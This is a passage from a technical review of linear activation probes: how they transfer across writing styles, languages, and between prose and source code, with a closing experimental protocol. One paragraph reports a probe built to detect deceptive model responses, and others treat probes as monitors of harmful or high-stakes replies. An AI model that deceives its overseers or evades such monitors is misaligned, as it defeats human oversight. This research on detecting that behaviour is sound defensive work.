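Kumar's probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary examples but failed when the style of the text changed. Adding examples in several styles to the training data raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from training. Kumar reports this improvement for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models, so it is only indirect evidence for the 1-billion-parameter model.

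How varied a probe's training data must be depends on the property it detects. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each property covered several kinds of conversation. For instruction-following, these included unjustified refusals and answers that contradicted a supplied document.

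With examples of the right kind, probes for all three properties learned quickly, reaching half of their eventual improvement after about 7 to 17 examples. The difference lay in how useful the other kinds were. These are medians for Gemma 3 27B on real conversations:

| Property | Kinds | AUROC from one kind to the others | Improvement kept without the target kind | Mixed examples worth one of the target kind |
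|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 4 | 0.87 | 95% | 1.5 |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 0.75 | 76% | 2.5 |
| Instruction followed | 6 | 0.59 | 51% | 4.7 |

Checkervarty estimates the last column from the transfer score. If K is the number of kinds and T the AUROC from one kind to the others, then

mixed examples worth one of the target kind ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For instruction-following, the estimate is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The estimate was within a factor of two on 12 of the 14 real test sets. An experimenter can therefore generate a small set for each kind of data they expect, train on one and test on the others. If transfer is poor, every kind needs its own training examples.

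Detailed prompts that told the generator which kinds to expect also helped most where transfer was poorest. With 590 synthetic examples, they raised AUROC for instruction-following by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators. The gain was 0.03 to 0.11 for high stakes and at most 0.03 for harmful replies.

The order of the three properties was the same in Llama 3.2 1B, but coverage was not enough for every property. The high-stakes probe was within 0.04 of its final AUROC after 110 examples, while the harmful-reply probe was still improving at 590. The instruction-following probe never learned the property. Training it on real examples would help show whether the synthetic data or the model caused this failure.

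### Asking the question before probing

Prompted probing adds a question about the property to the input and reads the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested it on GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. To detect violence, for example, they followed the passage with a yes-or-no question about whether it contained violence. The question prompts the model to collect the relevant information at that last token.

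Prompted probes generally needed fewer labels than ordinary last-token probes. Tillman and Mossing trained probes for harassment and violence on English text and tested them on other languages. They also tested transfer between single messages and conversations. When both kinds of probe performed equally well on familiar data, prompted probes matched or beat last-token probes on the new data in all four comparisons.

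The main drawback of prompted probes is the extra computation, because the model has to process the passage again with the question added. To monitor several properties, the model can process the passage once and then each question separately, as long as the questions come after the passage. The model's own answer is also an essential baseline. It was strong on several tasks without any training, and combining it with the prompted probe did little better than the better of the two alone.

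Apollo Research tried a related method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It appended a question about whether the last response was deceptive, followed by "No", and trained a probe on the resulting activations. This probe separated deceptive responses from control responses nearly perfectly, which the role-play probe could not do. Neither experiment used a small model. A 1-billion-parameter model may understand the question less well, so an experimenter should compare prompted and ordinary probes before committing to the extra computation.

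### Resetting the threshold

If a probe still ranks examples well on new data, a few labels from that data can be enough to correct its classifications. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, trained a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B to detect whether a video had already shown the evidence needed to answer a question. Its AUROC on a new benchmark was 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on that benchmark. But at the old threshold, it classified 99.3% of cases as having enough evidence, and its accuracy was 13.8%. Resetting the threshold with eight labelled videos raised accuracy to 86.5%.

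Most of that recovery came from matching the base rate. Evidence was missing in most cases, and even the best possible threshold was at most 2.8 percentage points more accurate than always giving the same answer. Experimenters should therefore compare the new accuracy with the accuracy of always predicting the most common label.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests the same remedy on a trained text detector, not a probe, over 31 benchmarks. Ten labelled examples per benchmark raised the median F1 score from 0.706 to 0.793, about three quarters of the gain from cross-validation, which reached 0.822. Even the cross-validated threshold failed on ten benchmarks, including some with very few negative examples, where flagging every text scored well.

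A strict limit on false alarms requires more labels. Setting a threshold for 5% false alarms on n harmless examples gives a true rate with a standard error of roughly √(0.05 × 0.95 / n). That is 4.9 percentage points with 20 examples and 1.3 with 300.

Using fewer classes may also help, but the evidence is weak. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), probes on Qwen3-1.7B were trained on one dataset and then scored the quality of maths solutions from another. F1 was about 10 to 25% for scores from one to five and 35 to 62% for two classes. With balanced classes, random guessing would give about 20% for five classes and 50% for two, so much of the apparent improvement may come from the easier task.

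## Testing probes on source code

Source code differs from prose in its tokens, layout and use of names, and the model may have seen little of it in training. The probing task often differs too. Any of these differences can lower a probe's score, so a useful test on code has to separate their effects.

### Tokens, layout and names

A tokenizer built for English cuts code into many small pieces. Hugging Face's *Training a new tokenizer from an old one* runs GPT-2's tokenizer on a short Python function. Below, vertical bars separate the tokens, ␣ stands for a space and ⏎ for a line break:

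```
def|␣add|_|n|umbers|(|a|,|␣b|):|⏎|
␣|␣|␣|␣"""|Add|␣the|␣two|␣numbers|␣`|a|`|␣and|␣`|b|`|."|""|⏎|
␣|␣|␣|␣return|␣a|␣+|␣b
```

The function takes 36 tokens, and eight of them contain only a space or a line break. In the function's name, "numbers" is split into "n" and "umbers", although the same word is a single token in the English description. Hugging Face then trained a new tokenizer on about 412,000 Python functions. It splits the function into 27 tokens, mainly because it treats a line break and the three spaces after it as one token.

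These differences affect pooling. Whitespace makes up 22% of the tokens averaged with GPT-2's tokenizer, but only 7% with the Python tokenizer. With GPT-2, the share grows with indentation, since a word indented by eight spaces has seven separate space tokens before it. A last-token probe would read the variable "b" in this example, but a line break if the file ended with one. It helps to print the tokens of a few examples and compute the mean both with and without whitespace tokens.

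Special markers need the same check. In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) found that their software had split the marker for a gap in the code into four ordinary tokens. Correcting this raised their probes' accuracy on CodeLlama 7B.

Even small changes in format can stop a probe from transferring. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), linear probes had to decode a signal injected into the activations of random networks. Their accuracy was 21 to 29% on new text with numbered sentences, but 11 or 12% on the same text without the numbers. Removing the numbers also shortened the text and shifted every later token.

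Code also relies heavily on exact repetition. A variable keeps the same name throughout a function, and its meaning may depend on a definition many lines earlier. Programmers usually choose informative names, which models can use as a shortcut. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) edited programs without changing their behaviour and looked for cases where a model then predicted the wrong data type. In one 70-line program, renaming the variable `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to the wrong type, `Repository`. Renamed copies of a program are good test data for a probe because the label stays the same while the names change.

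Training data also affect how well a probe works on code. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, so its training data included code only incidentally. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the Pile, which includes code from GitHub, and their tokenizer has single tokens for runs of spaces. If a probe works on code in Pythia-160M but not in GPT-2, which has the same number of layers, the training data or the tokenizer could be the reason. Indenting the code by one space per level helps to separate these two explanations. Python still accepts the code, and GPT-2's tokenizer no longer produces separate space tokens at the first level. If the GPT-2 probe then improves, the tokenizer was part of the problem.

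### From code to prose

A probe trained on code has worked on prose in at least one case with a small model. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) collected 1,368 programs that GPT-4o wrote for four sets of programming problems. When a program failed its tests, they looked for the smallest repair that made it pass, usually with help from stronger models. The repair showed which tokens and lines were wrong.

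They then ran the programs through Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B and trained a probe on its middle layer. The probe reduces each token's activation to 32 numbers, takes the maximum of each number over the tokens of a line, and applies logistic regression to those maximums. It can score a single token, a line or a whole program in the same way. Its AUROC on lines of code was 0.76.

Gros and Devanbu tested a probe of this kind, trained only on code, on 1,200 examples from HaluBench, a collection of correct and made-up answers in ordinary language. The AUROC was 0.72, but the probe was overconfident. They corrected its probabilities with Platt scaling:

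p = sigmoid(a·s + c)

where s is the probe's score and labelled examples from the new data determine a and c. With a positive a, this leaves the AUROC unchanged.

They measured the result with the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − B / [p₀(1 − p₀)]

where B is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes (0 or 1), and p₀ is the share of positive examples. Always predicting p₀ gives a skill of 0, and perfect predictions give 1. After rescaling, the skill on HaluBench was 0.07. On lines of code, it was 0.19.

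The choice of layer mattered more on the new data than on the old. On code, probes on most layers had similar skill, and those on the last layer had the least. On HaluBench, probes transferred worse when they used layers above the middle, or when they combined the middle layer with a later layer's vector for the previous token. Similarly, Stacey and colleagues found that, for correctness probes, layers that did similarly well on familiar data differed much more under distribution shift.

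It is harder to say how much of the available signal the code probe recovered. A probe trained on HaluBench would give an upper bound, and a classifier based only on answer length would show how much of the 0.72 score length could explain.

### From prose to code

In a larger study, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found almost no transfer in either direction. They trained classifiers to predict when a model would give a wrong answer, using five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code. The features were feedforward activations from every layer, each multiplied by the length of the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream. The smallest model had over 300,000 features. An L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero, reduced them to a small set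 of "hallucination neurons".

| Training domain → test domain | Mean AUROC, five models |
|---|---|
| Each domain → itself | 0.783 |
| Prose → other prose domains | 0.590 |
| Prose → code | 0.515 |
| Code → prose | 0.507 |
| Code → code | 0.585 |

The classifiers trained on code hardly worked on code, so they had little to transfer. Prose classifiers tested on code had a ceiling only 0.085 above chance. The code questions came from Devign, a dataset for detecting security vulnerabilities, and the label was whether the model had judged the vulnerability wrongly. Judging vulnerabilities differs from answering trivia questions in the task as well as the form of the text. Transfer between the prose domains was also poor, so the low scores on code are weak evidence that code itself was the obstacle.

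Test sets of 26 to 264 examples add a lot of noise. With 200 examples, half of them positive, the standard error of an AUROC near chance is about 0.04. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the code classifiers' average on code to 0.615, which is still too close to chance for a transfer test to show much.

A brief literature search found few tests of prose-trained probes on code in small models. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* reports the clearest result, in which a probe trained on Wikipedia text did better on Python than on Wikipedia text. The study fits a regression to predict the model's loss on each token (how improbable the model found the correct token) from its highest output probability and the length of the activation vector. It then trains a linear probe to predict whether the actual loss is higher than the regression predicts. In the 124-million-parameter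 GPT-2, the probe's partial correlation with the loss was 0.288 on Wikipedia text and 0.539 on Python.

The probe may score higher on Python because Python is an easier target, rather than because the probe is better suited to code. Comparing the probe trained on prose with one trained on Python would show how much of the available signal the first recovered. GPT-2's repeated space tokens could also inflate the correlation. They are easy to predict, so a probe that gave them all low scores could do well without distinguishing difficult tokens from easy ones elsewhere. Scoring the probe again without whitespace tokens would test this.

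The probed property also differs. Every token in any text has a loss, so this experiment changes the text but keeps the task the same. The experiment on hallucination neurons changed both.

### New sets of programming problems

Probes can also fail when both the training and test data are code. Gros and Devanbu trained their probe on three of the four problem sets and tested it on the fourth. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ consist of short functions, LiveCodeBench of competition problems, and RepoCod of functions from popular GitHub projects. The table gives skill on individual lines after rescaling on the test set. All the probes use activations from Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, but the programs came from GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Resampling is a baseline that needs no activations. The model writes five more versions of the program, and confidence in a token is the share of versions that keep it.

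| Test set | Probe, GPT-4o code | Resampling, GPT-4o code | Probe, Qwen code | Resampling, Qwen code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, in training and test | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| HumanEval+ held out | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MBPP+ held out | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| LiveCodeBench held out | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| RepoCod held out | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The probe outperformed resampling when the training data included all four sets, but it did much worse than resampling on held-out RepoCod problems, which are the most realistic. It scored lowest on RepoCod for the Qwen programs and on HumanEval+ for GPT-4o's programs, so Gros and Devanbu's statement that the probe transfers worst to RepoCod is true only of the Qwen programs.

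The fall from 0.19 also overstates the effect of the shift. GPT-4o passed 85% of the HumanEval+ problems in the final data but 25% of the RepoCod ones. Predicting the average pass rate of each program's source would give a skill of about 0.14 on whole programs from all four sets combined, but 0 within any one set. The probe may have gained some of its skill on lines by recognising their source too. It would be fairer to train one probe on all four sets, measure its skill within each, and compare that with the held-out results.

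### Recognising hard problems

A similar effect occurs between individual problems. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, of which nine pass, and ten for a hard problem, of which one passes. A probe gives every program for the easy problem the same high score and every program for the hard one the same low score. There are 10 × 10 pairs of a passing and a failing program:

- In 81 pairs, the passing program belongs to the easy problem and the failing one to the hard problem, so the ranking is correct.
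- In 18 pairs, both programs belong to the same problem, so they tie and count half.
- In one pair, the passing program belongs to the hard problem and the failing one to the easy problem, so the ranking is wrong.

The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the probe cannot distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one for the same problem. The AUROC is 0.5 when computed within each problem.

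In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested probes on Qwen3-Coder-30B. A linear probe on the last token of the problem, before the model had written any code, predicted whether the program would pass with an AUROC of 0.891 overall, but 0.514 among programs for the same problem. A probe on the last token of the finished code reached 0.895 overall and 0.620 within problems.

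Klassert's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), gives similar figures for the same model. Probes on the final layer had an AUROC of 0.863 at the first token of the model's response and 0.903 at the last token of its code. The difference between these scores is a better guide to what the code adds than either score alone.

Campos and colleagues also tested probes under two kinds of shift. They trained probes on competition problems from LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve calling software libraries, then did the same in the other direction. They also trained probes on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs in another of the three, keeping each problem in the same split in every language.

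The model read each finished program and answered whether it was correct, "Yes" or "No". A probe on the last prompt token then predicted either whether the program passed its tests or whether the model's verdict was right. The baseline was the model's own output probability. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder-30B:

| Training → test | Program correct: probe | Program correct: output probability | Verdict right: probe | Verdict right: output probability |
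|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench → itself | 0.844 | 0.815 | 0.699 | 0.672 |
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.656 | 0.650 | 0.480 | 0.552 |
| BigCodeBench → itself | 0.688 | 0.648 | 0.639 | 0.555 |
| BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.697 | 0.815 | 0.516 | 0.669 |
| One language → itself | 0.878 | 0.759 | 0.761 | 0.644 |
| One language → another | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.668 | 0.643 |

A probe trained to predict program correctness on LiveCodeBench lost 0.188 AUROC when tested on BigCodeBench. Most of the drop came from BigCodeBench being harder, since a probe trained on BigCodeBench scored only 0.032 higher there. In the other direction, the transferred probe scored 0.147 below a probe trained on LiveCodeBench. It also scored below the model's output probability, which needs no correctness labels for training.

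Changing the programming language did less harm, but the probe still lost most of its lead over the output probability. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.693 in a new language, almost the same as the output probability's 0.691. Among programs for the same problem in a new language, every method in both models had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64. These predictors can help decide which problems need extra testing, but they are poor at choosing the best of several programs.

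Probes for the model's verdict did not transfer reliably between the two benchmarks. Campos and colleagues improved transfer between languages in Qwen3-Coder by restricting the probe to six directions. They found these directions by swapping parts of the activation between two programs and checking whether the model's verdict changed accordingly. In a new language, the restricted probe had an AUROC of 0.728, versus 0.668 for the ordinary probe. Random sets of six directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the small number of directions does not explain the improvement. In gpt-oss-20b, the restricted probe had no advantage.

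### Controlling for prompt length

Long problem descriptions tend to describe hard problems, so a probe could predict failure from length alone. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tests this on Qwen3-4B with 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. Its probe reads the last prompt token before the model writes anything. To remove the effect of length, the study fits a straight line for each of the 2,560 coordinates and subtracts it:

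hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼn)

where n is the number of prompt tokens, and aⱼ and bⱼ come from the training tasks only.

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activation | 0.881 |
| Activation with length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Length explains little of the probe's success. Three nonlinear models that used only length did no better than 0.657. However, other signs of difficulty remain, such as the topic or an explicit limit on running time. The model made one first attempt per task, so we can't tell from these scores whether the probe predicts anything beyond the difficulty of the problem. A classifier that used LiveCodeBench's difficulty labels (easy, medium or hard) would be a stricter baseline.

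The study chose the layer for each split using only the training data. Over 50 splits, it chose layer 30 of 36 most often (16 times), followed by layer 29 (13 times). Layer 29 was the earliest tested, so an earlier layer might have done as well or better.

### Types in Java and Python

Some properties transfer well between programming languages, even in a small model. Gorgone and Carcassi generated 90,000 artificial programs in three versions: Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them. Names and literal values differed at random between versions. Each program contained a function call with part of the function's name missing, and probes read the activation at the position where the model had to fill the gap.

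One probe predicted the type of the function's argument and another predicted the type of its result, each from eight possible types. The table gives selectivity in percentage points for SantaCoder, a code model with 1.1 billion parameters. The control probes scored close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, so the maximum selectivity is about 87.5.

| Trained on | Argument: Java | Argument: annotated Python | Argument: plain Python | Result: Java | Result: annotated Python | Result: plain Python |
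|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 87 | 68 | 64 | 83 | 70 | 15 |
| Annotated Python | 48 | 86 | 73 | 77 | 79 | 17 |
| Plain Python | 73 | 86 | 85 | 53 | 54 | 40 |

Probes trained to detect the argument's type in any one of the three versions of the code also worked on the other two. Those trained on plain Python did best overall, perhaps because they could not rely on annotations and had to use cues that all three versions share.

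Probes identified the result type less well in plain Python, even when trained on it. Java and annotated Python state this type just before the call, so a probe can succeed if the model only carries the annotation forward. In plain Python, the model has to infer the type from the function and its argument. A probe trained on Java scored only 15 on plain Python, compared with 40 for a probe trained on plain Python.

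Probes on SantaCoder worked best at layers 11 to 13 of 24. When each variable's name suggested the wrong type, the selectivity of the plain-Python argument probe fell from 85 to 76 on plain Python and from 73 to 53 on Java.

Lucchetti and Guha provide evidence that models also use a representation of types that is shared across programming languages. They took a model's average activations on programs where it predicted the right type, and subtracted its average activations on edited versions where it predicted the wrong one. Adding this difference to the activations at five adjacent layers corrected 50 to 60% of the wrong predictions in TypeScript when the test combined all kinds of edit. Differences computed from TypeScript also improved predictions in Python, and vice versa. The models had 1 to 7 billion parameters.

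For properties that depend on what a program does, the probe itself might learn to interpret the code. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for this. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on programs that move a robot around a grid, and probed for the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A linear probe scored 63% and a two-layer neural network scored 82%. They then gave the commands different meanings, recomputed the labels and trained new probes on the same activations. If the activations had stored only the program's text, the new probes should have done about as well as the original ones. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the model had represented the original meanings.

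### A protocol for one property in prose and code

A clean test needs a property that means the same thing in both kinds of text. One possibility is whether a claim about a list is true:

| Form | Example of a true claim |
|---|---|
| Prose | The colours are red, blue, green and pink. They include blue. |
| Code | `colours = ["red", "blue", "green", "pink"]` followed by `assert "blue" in colours` |

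Without negation, a false claim names a colour that is not on the list, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether a word occurs twice. Half of the claims should therefore be negative, with "do not include" in prose and `not in` in code. If all four combinations of repetition and negation are equally common, neither predicts the label on its own.

For Llama 3.2 1B and 1,000 such lists, the test has six steps:

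1. Write every item in both forms and assign it, with both forms, to the training set (600 items), the validation set (200) or the test set (200).
2. Print the tokens of several examples, then cache the last-token activation at layer 0 and at each of the 16 layers.
3. At every layer, train one probe on prose and one on code (34 in all), standardising and tuning each one separately.
4. Plot validation scores against depth for both probes, alongside baselines that use length, word counts and the model's own output probability.
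5. Choose the layer using only the labels that will be available for the real detector. If it will have no labelled code, that means the prose validation set.
6. On the test items, fill in the two-way transfer matrix at the chosen layer, and record accuracy at the original threshold as well as AUROC.

The probe trained and tested on code gives the ceiling. If it has an AUROC of 0.90 and the prose probe has 0.74 on code, the recovered share is 60%. Other combinations call for different responses:

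| Prose → code | Code → code | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.90 | The ranking transfers | Check the accuracy, and reset the threshold if it is low |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | The prose probe relies on a cue or direction that does not work in code | Add code to the training data, and check the other layers |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | The ranking is reversed | Look for a feature whose relation to the label differs between the two forms |
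| 0.55 | 0.57 | Linear probes can read little from these activations | Check the labels, add examples, and try other layers and tokens |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | The code probe is a poor ceiling | Look for noisy labels or a fitting problem in the code data |

The fourth row resembles the results for hallucination neurons. With 200 test items, an AUROC of 0.57 is less than two standard errors above chance, so neither probe's score would be clear evidence of a signal.

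Training a probe on code and testing it on prose helps explain why a prose probe fails on code. If the code probe works on prose, the prose data may contain a shortcut that the code data lack. Gorgone and Carcassi's result-type probes show a similar asymmetry, as the probe trained on plain Python worked much better on Java than the Java probe did on plain Python.

When the prose and code probes each work only on their own kind of text, a third probe can show whether mixed training data would help. The experimenter first subtracts from each example the average training activation for its kind of text, which removes any constant offset between prose and code and needs no labels. The third probe then trains on 300 prose items and 300 different code items. If it comes close to both ceilings, one detector can serve both kinds of text. This would not prove that the model represents the property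 the same way in both, because a linear probe can add two unrelated directions. If the mixed probe falls well short of both ceilings even with more examples, two separate detectors are safer.

Short assertions are much simpler than real programs, so the test should then get harder one change at a time. The experimenter can rename `colours`, put the assertion inside an indented function, add unrelated lines between the list and the claim, and translate the code into Java. Each version keeps the original labels, so any drop in the score can be traced to the latest change. The last test should use complete files from repositories with no files in the training data, because Gros and Devanbu's probe did well on a mixture of familiar sources and much worse on a new one.
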